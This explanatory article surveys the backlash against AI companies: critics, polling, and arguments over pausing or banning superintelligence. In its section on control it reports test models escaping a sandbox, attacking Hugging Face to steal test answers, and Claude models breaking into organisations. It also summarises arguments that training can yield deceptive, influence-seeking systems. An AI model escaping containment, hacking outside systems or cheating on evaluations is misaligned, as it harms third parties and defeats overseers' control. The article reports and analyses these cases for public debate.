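# The backlash against the AI industry and the legitimacy of its critics

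## Who opposes the AI industry, and what it means to call criticism legitimate

The backlash against the AI industry is the broad rise since 2023 in public opposition to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), their products and their data centres. Data centres are buildings full of computers used to train and run AI models, and they need a lot of power and cooling. Much of the opposition concerns a few frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

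Critics of the AI industry share few premises. Some think the technology is so powerful that it may kill everyone, while others think its makers exaggerate what it can do. Many care about neither question and object to a data center near their homes. Companies and their supporters have replied to the arguments, but they have also dismissed the critics as people who hate technology, know too little about it, or hide their motives. Whether those responses are fair depends on what makes criticism legitimate, and people on every side use "legitimate" in several senses at once.

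### The main groups of critics

Safety-motivated critics oppose the companies' conduct mainly because advanced AI might escape human control or cause mass death. They worry most that a company may build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. These critics include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies today's models and who both signed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. People who find the fear absurd often call these critics "doomers".

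Critics in the ethics and accountability tradition focus on harm that AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, surveillance and propaganda. Some of them distrust the safety campaigners nearly as much as they distrust the companies. In 2023 the campaigners published a large open letter that cited a paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and others. Bender, Gebru and Mitchell all criticised the letter. Mitchell said that it took questionable ideas for granted and that ignoring present harms was a privilege some people did not have.

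Workers and artists have more immediate interests at stake. Employees fear losing their jobs, or keeping them on worse terms. Writers, illustrators and musicians object that companies trained models on their work without asking or paying. People who live near data centres worry about electricity bills, water, noise and land. Their demands are often the easiest to act on, since a local council may be able to refuse a permit whatever it thinks about the future of AI.

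An anti-technology movement opposes a wide class of modern technologies, not just particular products or uses, and sees AI as one more example. Critics of every other kind are called Luddites, after the English textile workers who broke machines from 1811, but the label fits many of them badly. The founder of the protest group PauseAI ran a software firm, and the founders of the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter, include a co-founder of Skype and a research scientist at DeepMind.

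These groups overlap, and people from several of them may sign the same petition. Elon Musk said he signed the 2023 letter out of fear for human survival, while the AI researcher Gary Marcus signed it because of risks such as machine-made propaganda. A teachers' union, a body of Christian leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck all supported a declaration that the institute organised in March 2026. This breadth helps a campaign politically, and it also means that a company cannot answer all its critics with one argument, because a reply that satisfies a teacher worried about her job may not reassure someone worried about extinction.

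### What three organisations demand

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and four others founded in 2014, works through open letters, grants and lobbying. In March 2023 it asked companies to pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months and in a way that outsiders could verify. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies refused. In October 2025 it asked instead for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely and strong public support for it. The pause would have stopped work then under way at the leading companies, while the prohibition has no end date but applies only to superintelligence. The declaration of March 2026 kept the prohibition and also called for safety tests before the release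 of consumer products and criminal liability for executives responsible for catastrophic harm.

The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The group wants a temporary halt to training the most powerful general AI systems. It also wants governments to set up an international agency modeled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Under its proposal, developers could train a general system only if they could guarantee its safety, and release it only after establishing that it had no dangerous capabilities.

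Stop AI, an American group founded in 2024 and based in Oakland, California, wants a ban on artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Its methods also differ from PauseAI's, and police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. A frontier lab could in principle satisfy PauseAI by proving its systems safe, however hard that would be, but to satisfy Stop AI it would have to give up on artificial general intelligence, which some labs exist to build.

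### From the pause letter to the 2026 midterms

The open letter of March 2023 drew thousands of signatures, some from heads of AI companies. Musk predicted that the leading developers would ignore it, and they did not pause. A handful of people attended PauseAI's first protest that May, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. In November its members stood outside the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England, and in February 2024 they gathered at OpenAI's headquarters, partly because the company had relaxed its rule against military use of its models. On 13 May 2024 the movement held protests in thirteen countries ahead of a second summit, in Seoul.

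Over the next two years the opposition grew broader, and some of it became more confrontational. Stop AI's blockades led to a criminal trial, and in November 2025 the San Francisco public defender's office served Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a subpoena while he was on stage at a public event. Signatories of the call to prohibit superintelligence, published a few weeks earlier, included Nobel laureates, a former US national security adviser and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. In April 2026 Altman's home was attacked. By September more than a million people had signed the institute's March declaration.

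The debate over AI entered ordinary politics in autumn 2026. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that data centres had become prominent in major races before the midterm elections. They wrote that even leaders of companies building frontier models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump resisted one for fear of losing ground to China. On 5 October a small group of supporters of restrictions held up signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. Most of the street protests have been similarly small.

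### How many people are concerned

Small crowds are a poor guide to how many people agree with them. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys, and in every one more people viewed AI negatively than positively. It includes only surveys that recruit respondents at random, because polls that anyone can join are sometimes badly wrong. In one poll of that kind, a fifth of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth; when the pollster Pew asked a random sample the same question, 3% did.

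The size of the majority depends a good deal on the question. Where pollsters offer a middle answer, many people take it, and only 9% chose the positive answer in the surveys by Pew and Gallup. Questions about pace give steadier results. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre in Chicago, found that 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported almost the same figure, 63%, even though Pew also let people answer "not sure". Fewer of Pew's respondents called the pace about right, which suggests, as far as one can tell from two polls seven months apart, that most of those who answered "not sure" would otherwise have said the pace was about right.

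Wording matters most when polls ask about extinction. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı gave the sample as 1,202 people in *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026). "Could potentially" sets a low bar, and someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred might honestly answer "somewhat concerned". When pollsters for the magazine The Argument asked voters whether extinction was likely, 27% said it was. Yet only 6% of the same voters named AI among their two most important issues, as Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. That title is a little unfair, since a voter may care a great deal about the issue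 that comes third, but far more voters are concerned about extinction than treat AI as a top issue.

| Pollster and dates (2026) | US sample | Question, in short | Answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 adults | Does more AI in daily life make you excited or concerned? | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% a middle answer | Roser |
| Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post, 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good"; milder answers not listed | Roser |
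| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Ortutay and Sanders |
| Pew, 17–23 February | Adults | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure | Pew Research Center |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | 1,202 adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all | Quinnipiac University Poll |
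| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Is human extinction because of AI likely? | 27% likely | Jain |

The public's preferred remedies are closer to those of moderate campaigners than to those of radical ones. When Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for what US companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, which is close to what PauseAI asks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow development without stopping it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. These results do not necessarily show agreement with safety-motivated critics, since 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI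 agents acting on their own. The poll also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, a complaint that critics of any kind could share.

Concern about AI crosses party lines but is stronger among Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The gap seems to be recent. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives had this worry in 2023, and that the figures have since moved to 61% and 44%. YouGov recruits volunteers for its panel, so its exact numbers deserve less weight than those in the table, but the method can't easily explain a 19-point rise among liberals and almost no change among conservatives.

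Americans are also unusual in their views of AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones. Gallup's own account, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), notes high levels of worry in Western countries. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026), a survey of 32 countries, found the same divide, with people in Asia and Latin America more often excited about AI products and people in Europe and North America more often nervous. Across all 32 countries, excitement and nervousness are almost level, and the same person often reports both.

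Ipsos's figures jumped between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, and have moved little since. Much of the worry may therefore be older than the organised opposition. This is less clear in the United States, where YouGov's figures point to a real shift since 2023, and Pew's ratio of concerned to excited people has risen from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one.

### Four meanings of "legitimate"

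These numbers can't show whether the critics are right, and experts and the public often see AI differently. Nor can the numbers show whether the criticism is legitimate, because the word has at least four meanings. It can mean that the critic keeps within the law; that the critic sincerely believes the complaint and gives the real reasons for it; that the company or authority ought to listen to the critic and reply; or that the critic is correct.

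A company that wants to build a data centre outside a small town might face a false rumour that its cooling system will drain the wells and an accurate complaint that its generators will break the noise limit.

- A lobbyist for a rival firm, who lives far away and believes none of it, repeats the rumour about the wells in a newspaper advertisement. He is within the law, and that is all one can say for him.
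- A stranger cuts the fence because he is certain that the computers hold the souls of the dead. He is sincere.
- A farmer who drinks from one of the wells chains the gate shut and shouts about the water. He has read the survey and knows the wells are safe; he wants a better price for his field. The company still owes him an answer about his own water.
- A vandal whom the lobbyist has paid sprays the noise complaint on a wall, without knowing or caring whether it is true. He happens to be correct.

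Real cases are rarely so clear-cut, but people often confuse judging a critic with judging the critic's claim. Someone shows that a critic took money from a competitor, then proceeds as if the claim were false. Or a critic turns out to be sincere and well informed, and supporters treat the claim as proved. Evidence about motive or conduct can be a good reason to check a claim more carefully, but it doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

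Legitimate criticism is best understood as criticism that is entitled to a hearing and an answer, whether or not it turns out to be correct, because nobody can sort critics by who is correct while a dispute is still open. People disagree about what earns that entitlement. One candidate is good faith, which means saying what one believes, giving one's real reasons, and being open to correction. Another is standing, a person's entitlement to take part in judging a matter, which might come from knowledge, from exposure to the effects, or from citizenship alone. The survey finding that 73% of Americans are concerned is weak evidence about what AI will do, but if citizenship gives standing, it is a fair reason for companies and governments to answer them.

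The same distinctions apply to what companies say. An executive who warns that AI is dangerous may be sincere but wrong, or may be right and also hope for rules that would burden smaller rivals. A company's claim that its product is safe can be lawful even if it is untrue.

### Criticism, opposition, resistance and sabotage

The meaning of "legitimate" also depends on whether it describes criticism or opposition. Criticism is a reasoned claim that something is wrong. Opposition is an attempt to stop or change it through accepted channels such as votes, lawsuits, lobbying and planning objections. People often do both, but not always. An engineer who reports a fault in a model may want the product to succeed, and a competitor may fight a data centre without having a complaint they could make in public.

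Resistance means withholding cooperation or obstructing work. It can be lawful, as when an illustrator refuses to work with AI tools, or unlawful, as when protesters block an entrance. Sabotage means deliberately damaging property or systems to make the work fail. The Luddites' attacks on textile machines are the classic case. Violence against people is a separate category, and most critics who would defend a blockade would not defend such violence.

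A critic can move from one of these to another without changing the argument. When members of Stop AI sit down in front of OpenAI's doors, their case against artificial general intelligence is no better or worse than when they print it on a leaflet. But sitting there changes which laws they may be breaking and what the company can fairly ask the police to do.

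## How critics worried about AI safety make their case

Critics worried about AI safety rely mostly on one argument. They say AI companies are trying to build systems that surpass people at nearly everything, and nobody knows how to control such a system reliably. They add that competition stops any one company from slowing down, so limits have to come from outside the companies. Critics who accept this argument still make very different demands, from inspections to a worldwide ban, because they disagree about how likely disaster is and who should bear the burden of proof.

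### The attempt to build superintelligence

Critics can base the first premise largely on the companies' own statements of their aim. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Two days later it revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

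Critics worry most about AI that does AI research, since each generation of models could then speed up work on the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Anthropic described three possible futures in a June 2026 essay on the subject, "When AI builds itself", which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety summarised in *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Progress might level off, which Anthropic thought unlikely. AI might keep speeding up research under human oversight. Or AI might come to run the whole process, which could lead to superintelligence.

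One objection is that a model may excel at mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answers, but remain unreliable at work that is harder to check. Progress could also stall for lack of chips or power, and some people regard all talk of superintelligence as hype. The critics can accept much of this, since their argument depends only on a fair chance that the companies succeed. A company that raises money to build superintelligence can hardly ask the public to assume it will fail. The premise is weaker on timing. Nobody knows whether superintelligence is three years away or thirty, and a strict limit that might be urgent in the first case might be premature in the second.

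### The problem of control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, state the second premise most starkly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers build a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and they can't tell from those numbers what the model will pursue in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured humans who liked energy-rich food but produced a species that makes calorie-free sweeteners. Training a system to be helpful might likewise leave it with aims that only looked like helpfulness during training.

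Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI system much more capable than people could destroy humanity without hating it, by taking the energy and materials that people need to live. Engineers usually learn from failures, but the first serious failure of such a system might leave nobody alive to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

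Few other critics are so certain. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) compares this with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, or 10% when the question specified a loss of control. These estimates are judgements with no experiment behind them, but they show that one can reject the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares and still think the risk is far too high.

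The best recent evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one unreleased, inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to cut them off from the internet. OpenAI had removed their usual safeguards for the test. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the models broke out without being told to and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the test's answers. They were outside the sandbox for several days before OpenAI noticed. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that several Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, as early as April.

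These incidents strongly support part of the premise. Two leading companies failed to contain their models, and one discovered its failures only because a rival's had become public. The evidence for extinction is much weaker. The companies had given the models hacking tasks, OpenAI had switched off its models' safeguards, and the damage appears limited. The OpenAI models' behavior also looks more like cheating on a test than a plan to take power.

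But the cheating may itself be a warning. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that training rewards systems for what people can measure, which is not always what they want. He wrote that it might also produce systems that seek influence, because influence helps them score well. A model that learns to score well by any available means would be most dangerous once it could deceive or overpower the people who score it.

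Company executives reply that more powerful models mostly follow users' intentions better, and that future models will help researchers find better methods of control. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described better techniques for training models and monitoring their outputs, but it also described significant gaps and said it was often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm. Nolan points out that a more powerful model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it departs from what its users intend. A company that relies on AI to find better methods of control also has to trust that AI before it has those methods.

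People inside the companies concede the critics' main point, that developers don't yet know how to control a superintelligent system. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. These statements are about as much support as one could expect for a claim about a system that does not exist. They don't show that control is impossible, or that a failure would kill everyone.

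### Competition between companies

People in charge who believe this usually say they don't stop because stopping alone would be useless. In its June essay, Anthropic said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development, but indicated that it would not pause by itself because that would let the least cautious developers catch up. In July, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

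The companies' behaviour is mixed evidence for this premise. Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated the July incidents, so a company can slow down alone, at least briefly. But on 28 August, a few days before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company that felt trapped in a race ought to welcome rules that also bind its rivals. OpenAI might answer that it objects to particular state laws and would accept a good national one, and Pachocki has said he favours binding rules on pace. Even so, its lobbying makes OpenAI look partly responsible for the trap.

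It is therefore easier to defend the weaker premise that a company slowing down alone loses money, staff and influence, and may not make the world much safer. The company has a strong incentive not to slow down, but it still has a choice.

In September 2025 three activists went on hunger strike to press the companies on that choice. Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and demanded that the company stop racing. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held their strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Trazzi asked only that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, publicly promise that the company would stop releasing frontier models if the other labs did the same. DeepMind would have had to stop only if its rivals did, so the demand was a fair test of whether competition is the real obstacle. The strikes ended without any such promise.

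### From regulation to a ban

These critics argue that if companies can't or won't restrain themselves, someone else must, but they disagree about how. The mildest demand is for rules that let development continue. In October 2026 Hinton, Bengio and some 400 other scientists asked for an international AI regulator and for companies to make breaches public, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. The Frontier Act, proposed in the US Congress, would let the government suspend the development, release or internal use of models that pose an "imminent catastrophic risk". Including internal use matters because one of the models that attacked Hugging Face had never been released.

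*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review, recommends a stricter approach, a treaty that sets a threshold based on computing power. Developers above the threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. Development would continue by default, but an international network of government safety institutes could pause it if the risk was unacceptable.

PauseAI would put the burden of proof on the developer. PauseAI (2024) sets out its proposal roughly as follows:

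1. Governments negotiate a treaty at a summit, and all members of the United Nations sign it.
2. The treaty creates an international agency, which approves releases and also approves new training runs above a certain size. PauseAI suggests a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.
3. Nobody may train a general model more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety can be guaranteed. A model counts as more powerful if it has over a trillion parameters, if its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations, or if its makers expect it to exceed GPT-4's abilities.
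4. Inspectors check compliance by tracking chips, monitoring energy use, visiting data centres and chip factories, and encouraging whistleblowers.
5. Developers may release a model only once independent testers have established that it has no dangerous capabilities, and even a safe superintelligence would need strong democratic control.

This version dates from October 2024, and the leading models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, so the third step would now stop nearly all frontier training. PauseAI exempts narrow systems, such as software that recognises cancer in medical images. It also admits that the control problem may have no solution, in which case the pause should be permanent. Because training keeps getting cheaper, PauseAI suggests that governments may eventually have to limit the publication of new algorithms and the improvement of computer hardware. Many people who would accept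 inspections of a few giant data centres would object to those limits.

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement applies only to superintelligence, but it is stricter than PauseAI's proposal in one way. It requires public support as well as scientific consensus, so a developer could satisfy every expert and still face a prohibition. Legislators took up the idea in September 2026, when the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the US Congress.

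Opponents say that nobody can enforce a ban on something that nobody can identify in advance. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares drafted to accompany their book shows how serious this problem is. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test for. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who breaks its limits on AI development without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, it would restrict ordinary AI research that falls well short of superintelligence. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest making it illegal to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

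Limits this strict also need powerful enforcers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that it seems dangerous to treat an extreme concentration of power as the only safe path. The critics can partly answer this by pointing out that whoever won a race to superintelligence would hold more power than any inspector. But an agency that could enter chip factories and suppress algorithms would itself need close supervision, and the proposals cover this in less detail than supervision of the companies.

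### Resignations and the call to leave

Some critics direct their demands at the people who build AI. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were locked in a race to get there first, on the theory that no rival would be as responsible. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure it was under, but not fake.

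Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he gained nothing by exaggerating what the company could build. This helps to show that he was sincere, as do the reactions of colleagues who stayed. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

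Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). This is consistent with his estimate of more than 10%, which covers a decade in which companies may build far more capable systems. A newspaper reader who saw only that estimate might wrongly conclude that he thought today's chatbots could kill everyone.

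Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development. This answers a charge of carelessness better than it answers Coxon, who had compared the safeguards with what superintelligence would require. Having stronger safeguards than competitors does not show that they are strong enough for that.

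Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views. Jan Leike's post, which made a nearly identical complaint about OpenAI's safety culture when he left the company in 2024, drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg observes that this difference in reach doesn't show that Coxon's claim was more credible than earlier ones. Politicians still responded, and within about two days the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". A commentator at Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon had appealed mainly to fellow researchers, which left everyone else with little to do.

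David Robinson made a more practical criticism. He had led the writing of the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, and on 3 October he explained in The Atlantic why he had quit. OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson argued that this guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted the kind of rigour found in nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

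That answer rather misses his point, because he was criticising the method of strengthening safeguards after each problem. A better defence would be that trial and error has made many technologies safer, and that laboratory tests can't reveal everything that millions of users will do. Trial and error works well for mistakes that people can survive and correct. Robinson's complaint also doesn't depend on superintelligence. Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched could still agree that a company whose models break into other firms should move more carefully.

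Five days later, Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He wrote that he had ignored warnings about his own field for years because he wanted to continue work he loved. He argued that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He invited researchers to join groups like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. So he is also recruiting, but his argument for leaving the companies doesn't depend on researchers joining LawZero.

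There is a good case for staying. Employees have far more information and resources than outsiders, as Bengio grants. If the most worried employees leave, the remaining staff will be less cautious on average, and a company can usually replace a researcher. Much of what the public knows about the risks also comes from people inside. Hubinger's and Marks's statements attracted notice because they still worked at Anthropic, and an open letter from a thousand former employees would worry a company less than one from current employees it depends on.

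Coxon, however, described people who are nearly resigned to the race, and who keep working and try to make their own part as safe as possible. Someone who stays to have influence should be able to say what they have changed or what would make them leave. Without such a test, "I do more good inside" can justify staying no matter what the company does. Leaving has the most effect when many people leave together or when the person leaving has rare skills. For a junior researcher who would be leaving alone and has real influence over safety decisions, staying may well be better.

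### The race with China

The Trump administration's main objection to slowing AI development is that China would not slow down. "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026. A country with much better AI might gain a decisive military or economic advantage, and people who dislike how American companies behave may dislike the prospect of Chinese dominance even more.

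Bessent's objection is strongest against the United States stopping alone, which few of the critics propose as a lasting policy. PauseAI says that nobody can expect countries to give up a competitive advantage for long if others do not, although it also urges the United States to begin at once. A joint slowdown would depend on each side being able to check the other. Training frontier models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and a handful of firms control the supply, so inspectors could count the chips. But *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), which argues for a treaty, acknowledges that it is hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. China has also reportedly begun large-scale production of its own chipmaking machines, which would gradually weaken any control that relies on foreign suppliers.

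American and Chinese leaders discussed AI safety in Beijing in 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*, and the two countries began a dialogue on AI that September. These talks are weak evidence that China would accept limits on AI, since governments often talk without agreeing to anything, but they do count against the claim that China would never consider such limits.

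Critics also deny that winning a race with China would help. Bengio wrote that neither country and none of the companies are prepared to build AI safely. If that is right, the winner would lose control of its own system, and the loser would fare no better. Both governments would then prefer a joint halt to victory, and the remaining problem would be trusting each other to comply. But if the first country to build superintelligence could probably control it, each government would be tempted to race even while the other held back. The argument about China therefore depends largely on how likely the winner is to lose control. Someone who puts that chance at 90% should see little point in winning. Someone who puts it at 10% could reasonably see falling behind a rival as the greater danger, though a halt that both sides could verify might still be better than a race.

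### The cost of delay

Other opponents point to the people AI could save. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will cause deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to spread the fear of superintelligence, made a more careful version of the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He reasons that everyone now alive will die without some great medical advance, so building superintelligence resembles risky surgery for a fatal illness. He finds that even a high risk of catastrophe can be worth taking if only the interests of existing people count. In his models, the best course is often to move quickly until superintelligence is near, then pause briefly before full deployment.

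About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of the world's population. Suppose that superintelligence would immediately prevent every death, which is about as generous an assumption as possible. A year's delay would then save more existing people than would die because of it if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Someone who put that chance at 10%, and thought that waiting could remove it completely, should accept a delay of up to about fourteen years. If waiting removed only half the risk, the limit would be seven years. If superintelligence prevented only half of all deaths, either limit would double.

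On these numbers, a pause of a few years is easy to defend if researchers use the time well, but a ban without an end date is much harder to defend for anyone who counts only people now alive. Counting future generations changes the result, because extinction would prevent them all from existing, while delaying AI would only make some of them wait for its benefits. Critics add that much of the medical benefit could come from the narrow systems that PauseAI would not restrict. However, general models now do scientific work too, and the line between the two is hard to draw.

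Bostrom's comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient can weigh the odds and refuse the operation. If a few companies build superintelligence, they will have taken the risk for eight billion people without asking most of them.

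## How workers, artists and neighbours of data centres make their case

Workers, artists and people who live near data centres object, as safety-motivated critics do, to decisions that companies make without them, but the effects they describe are more personal. Most complain both about harm, such as a lost job or a higher electricity bill, and about procedure, because nobody consulted them or because the plan was kept secret.

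Complaints about noise and complaints about secrecy need different evidence. A company can answer a claim about noise by measuring the sound at the fence, but that doesn't justify a secret agreement with the mayor. Officials can also follow an open and careful process and still approve a building that keeps a whole street awake.

### Workers: replacement, surveillance and a say

The most familiar complaint is that AI will replace workers, and the English Luddites had a similar fear about the machines of their time. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* cites an estimate that AI could displace one in eleven workers. It adds that Microsoft offered buyouts to 60,000 employees, and that Barclays announced 5,000 job cuts while its profits soared. These announcements don't show that AI was the cause. A company may cut staff to pay for data centres or because it hired too many people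 earlier, and may credit AI because efficiency makes it look good to investors.

Early research on AI's effect on workers was mixed. In 2025 economists at Stanford found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work. A Danish study the same year found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours. Both findings can be right if employers respond first by hiring fewer beginners, which has little effect on the pay of people who already have jobs.

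Industry leaders disagree about whether AI will reduce employment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected that and argued that more productive companies hire more people. Huang may be right about the economy as a whole, but that would be no comfort to a 50-year-old translator whose trade has disappeared.

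Surveillance raises a different problem, because workers keep their jobs but software watches or judges their work. In 2021 Uber Eats removed Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in England, from its app after facial recognition software repeatedly failed to match his selfies to his photograph. He brought a discrimination claim, which Uber settled in 2024. Uber said its checks included human review. Britain's equality regulator, which had supported the claim, said nobody had warned Manjang or given him a clear way to challenge the result. Because of the settlement, no tribunal decided whether the software worked worse on Black faces. His complaint about procedure didn't depend on this, since even accurate software sometimes makes mistakes, and the people affected need a way to appeal.

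Workers may want a say in how AI is used without wanting it banned. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months in 2023, partly over AI. Their new contract let writers use AI if the studio agreed, but a studio could not require it and had to tell writers when material it gave them came from AI. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) observed in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, a study of 43 disputes, that unions and employee groups often make such demands before any harm has occurred. That timing makes sense because workers have much more bargaining power before a company reorganises around the software than after. But few workers can stop an industry as screenwriters can, and the poorly paid people who label data for AI companies have less power than most.

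### Artists and authors: consent and pay

Artists and authors say companies harmed them by training models on their work, because the models now produce cheap substitutes for it. They also say a company should ask before it uses someone's work, a complaint that even an author whose sales have not changed can make.

The companies reply that a model learns patterns from books much as a student does, and that US law allows some kinds of copying without permission as "fair use". OpenAI told a committee of Britain's House of Lords that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted material. This mainly shows that the material is valuable, which seems like a reason to pay for it. A stronger argument is that no company could find and negotiate with the owner of every page on the web. That argument is weaker for books, because most have a publisher the companies could contact.

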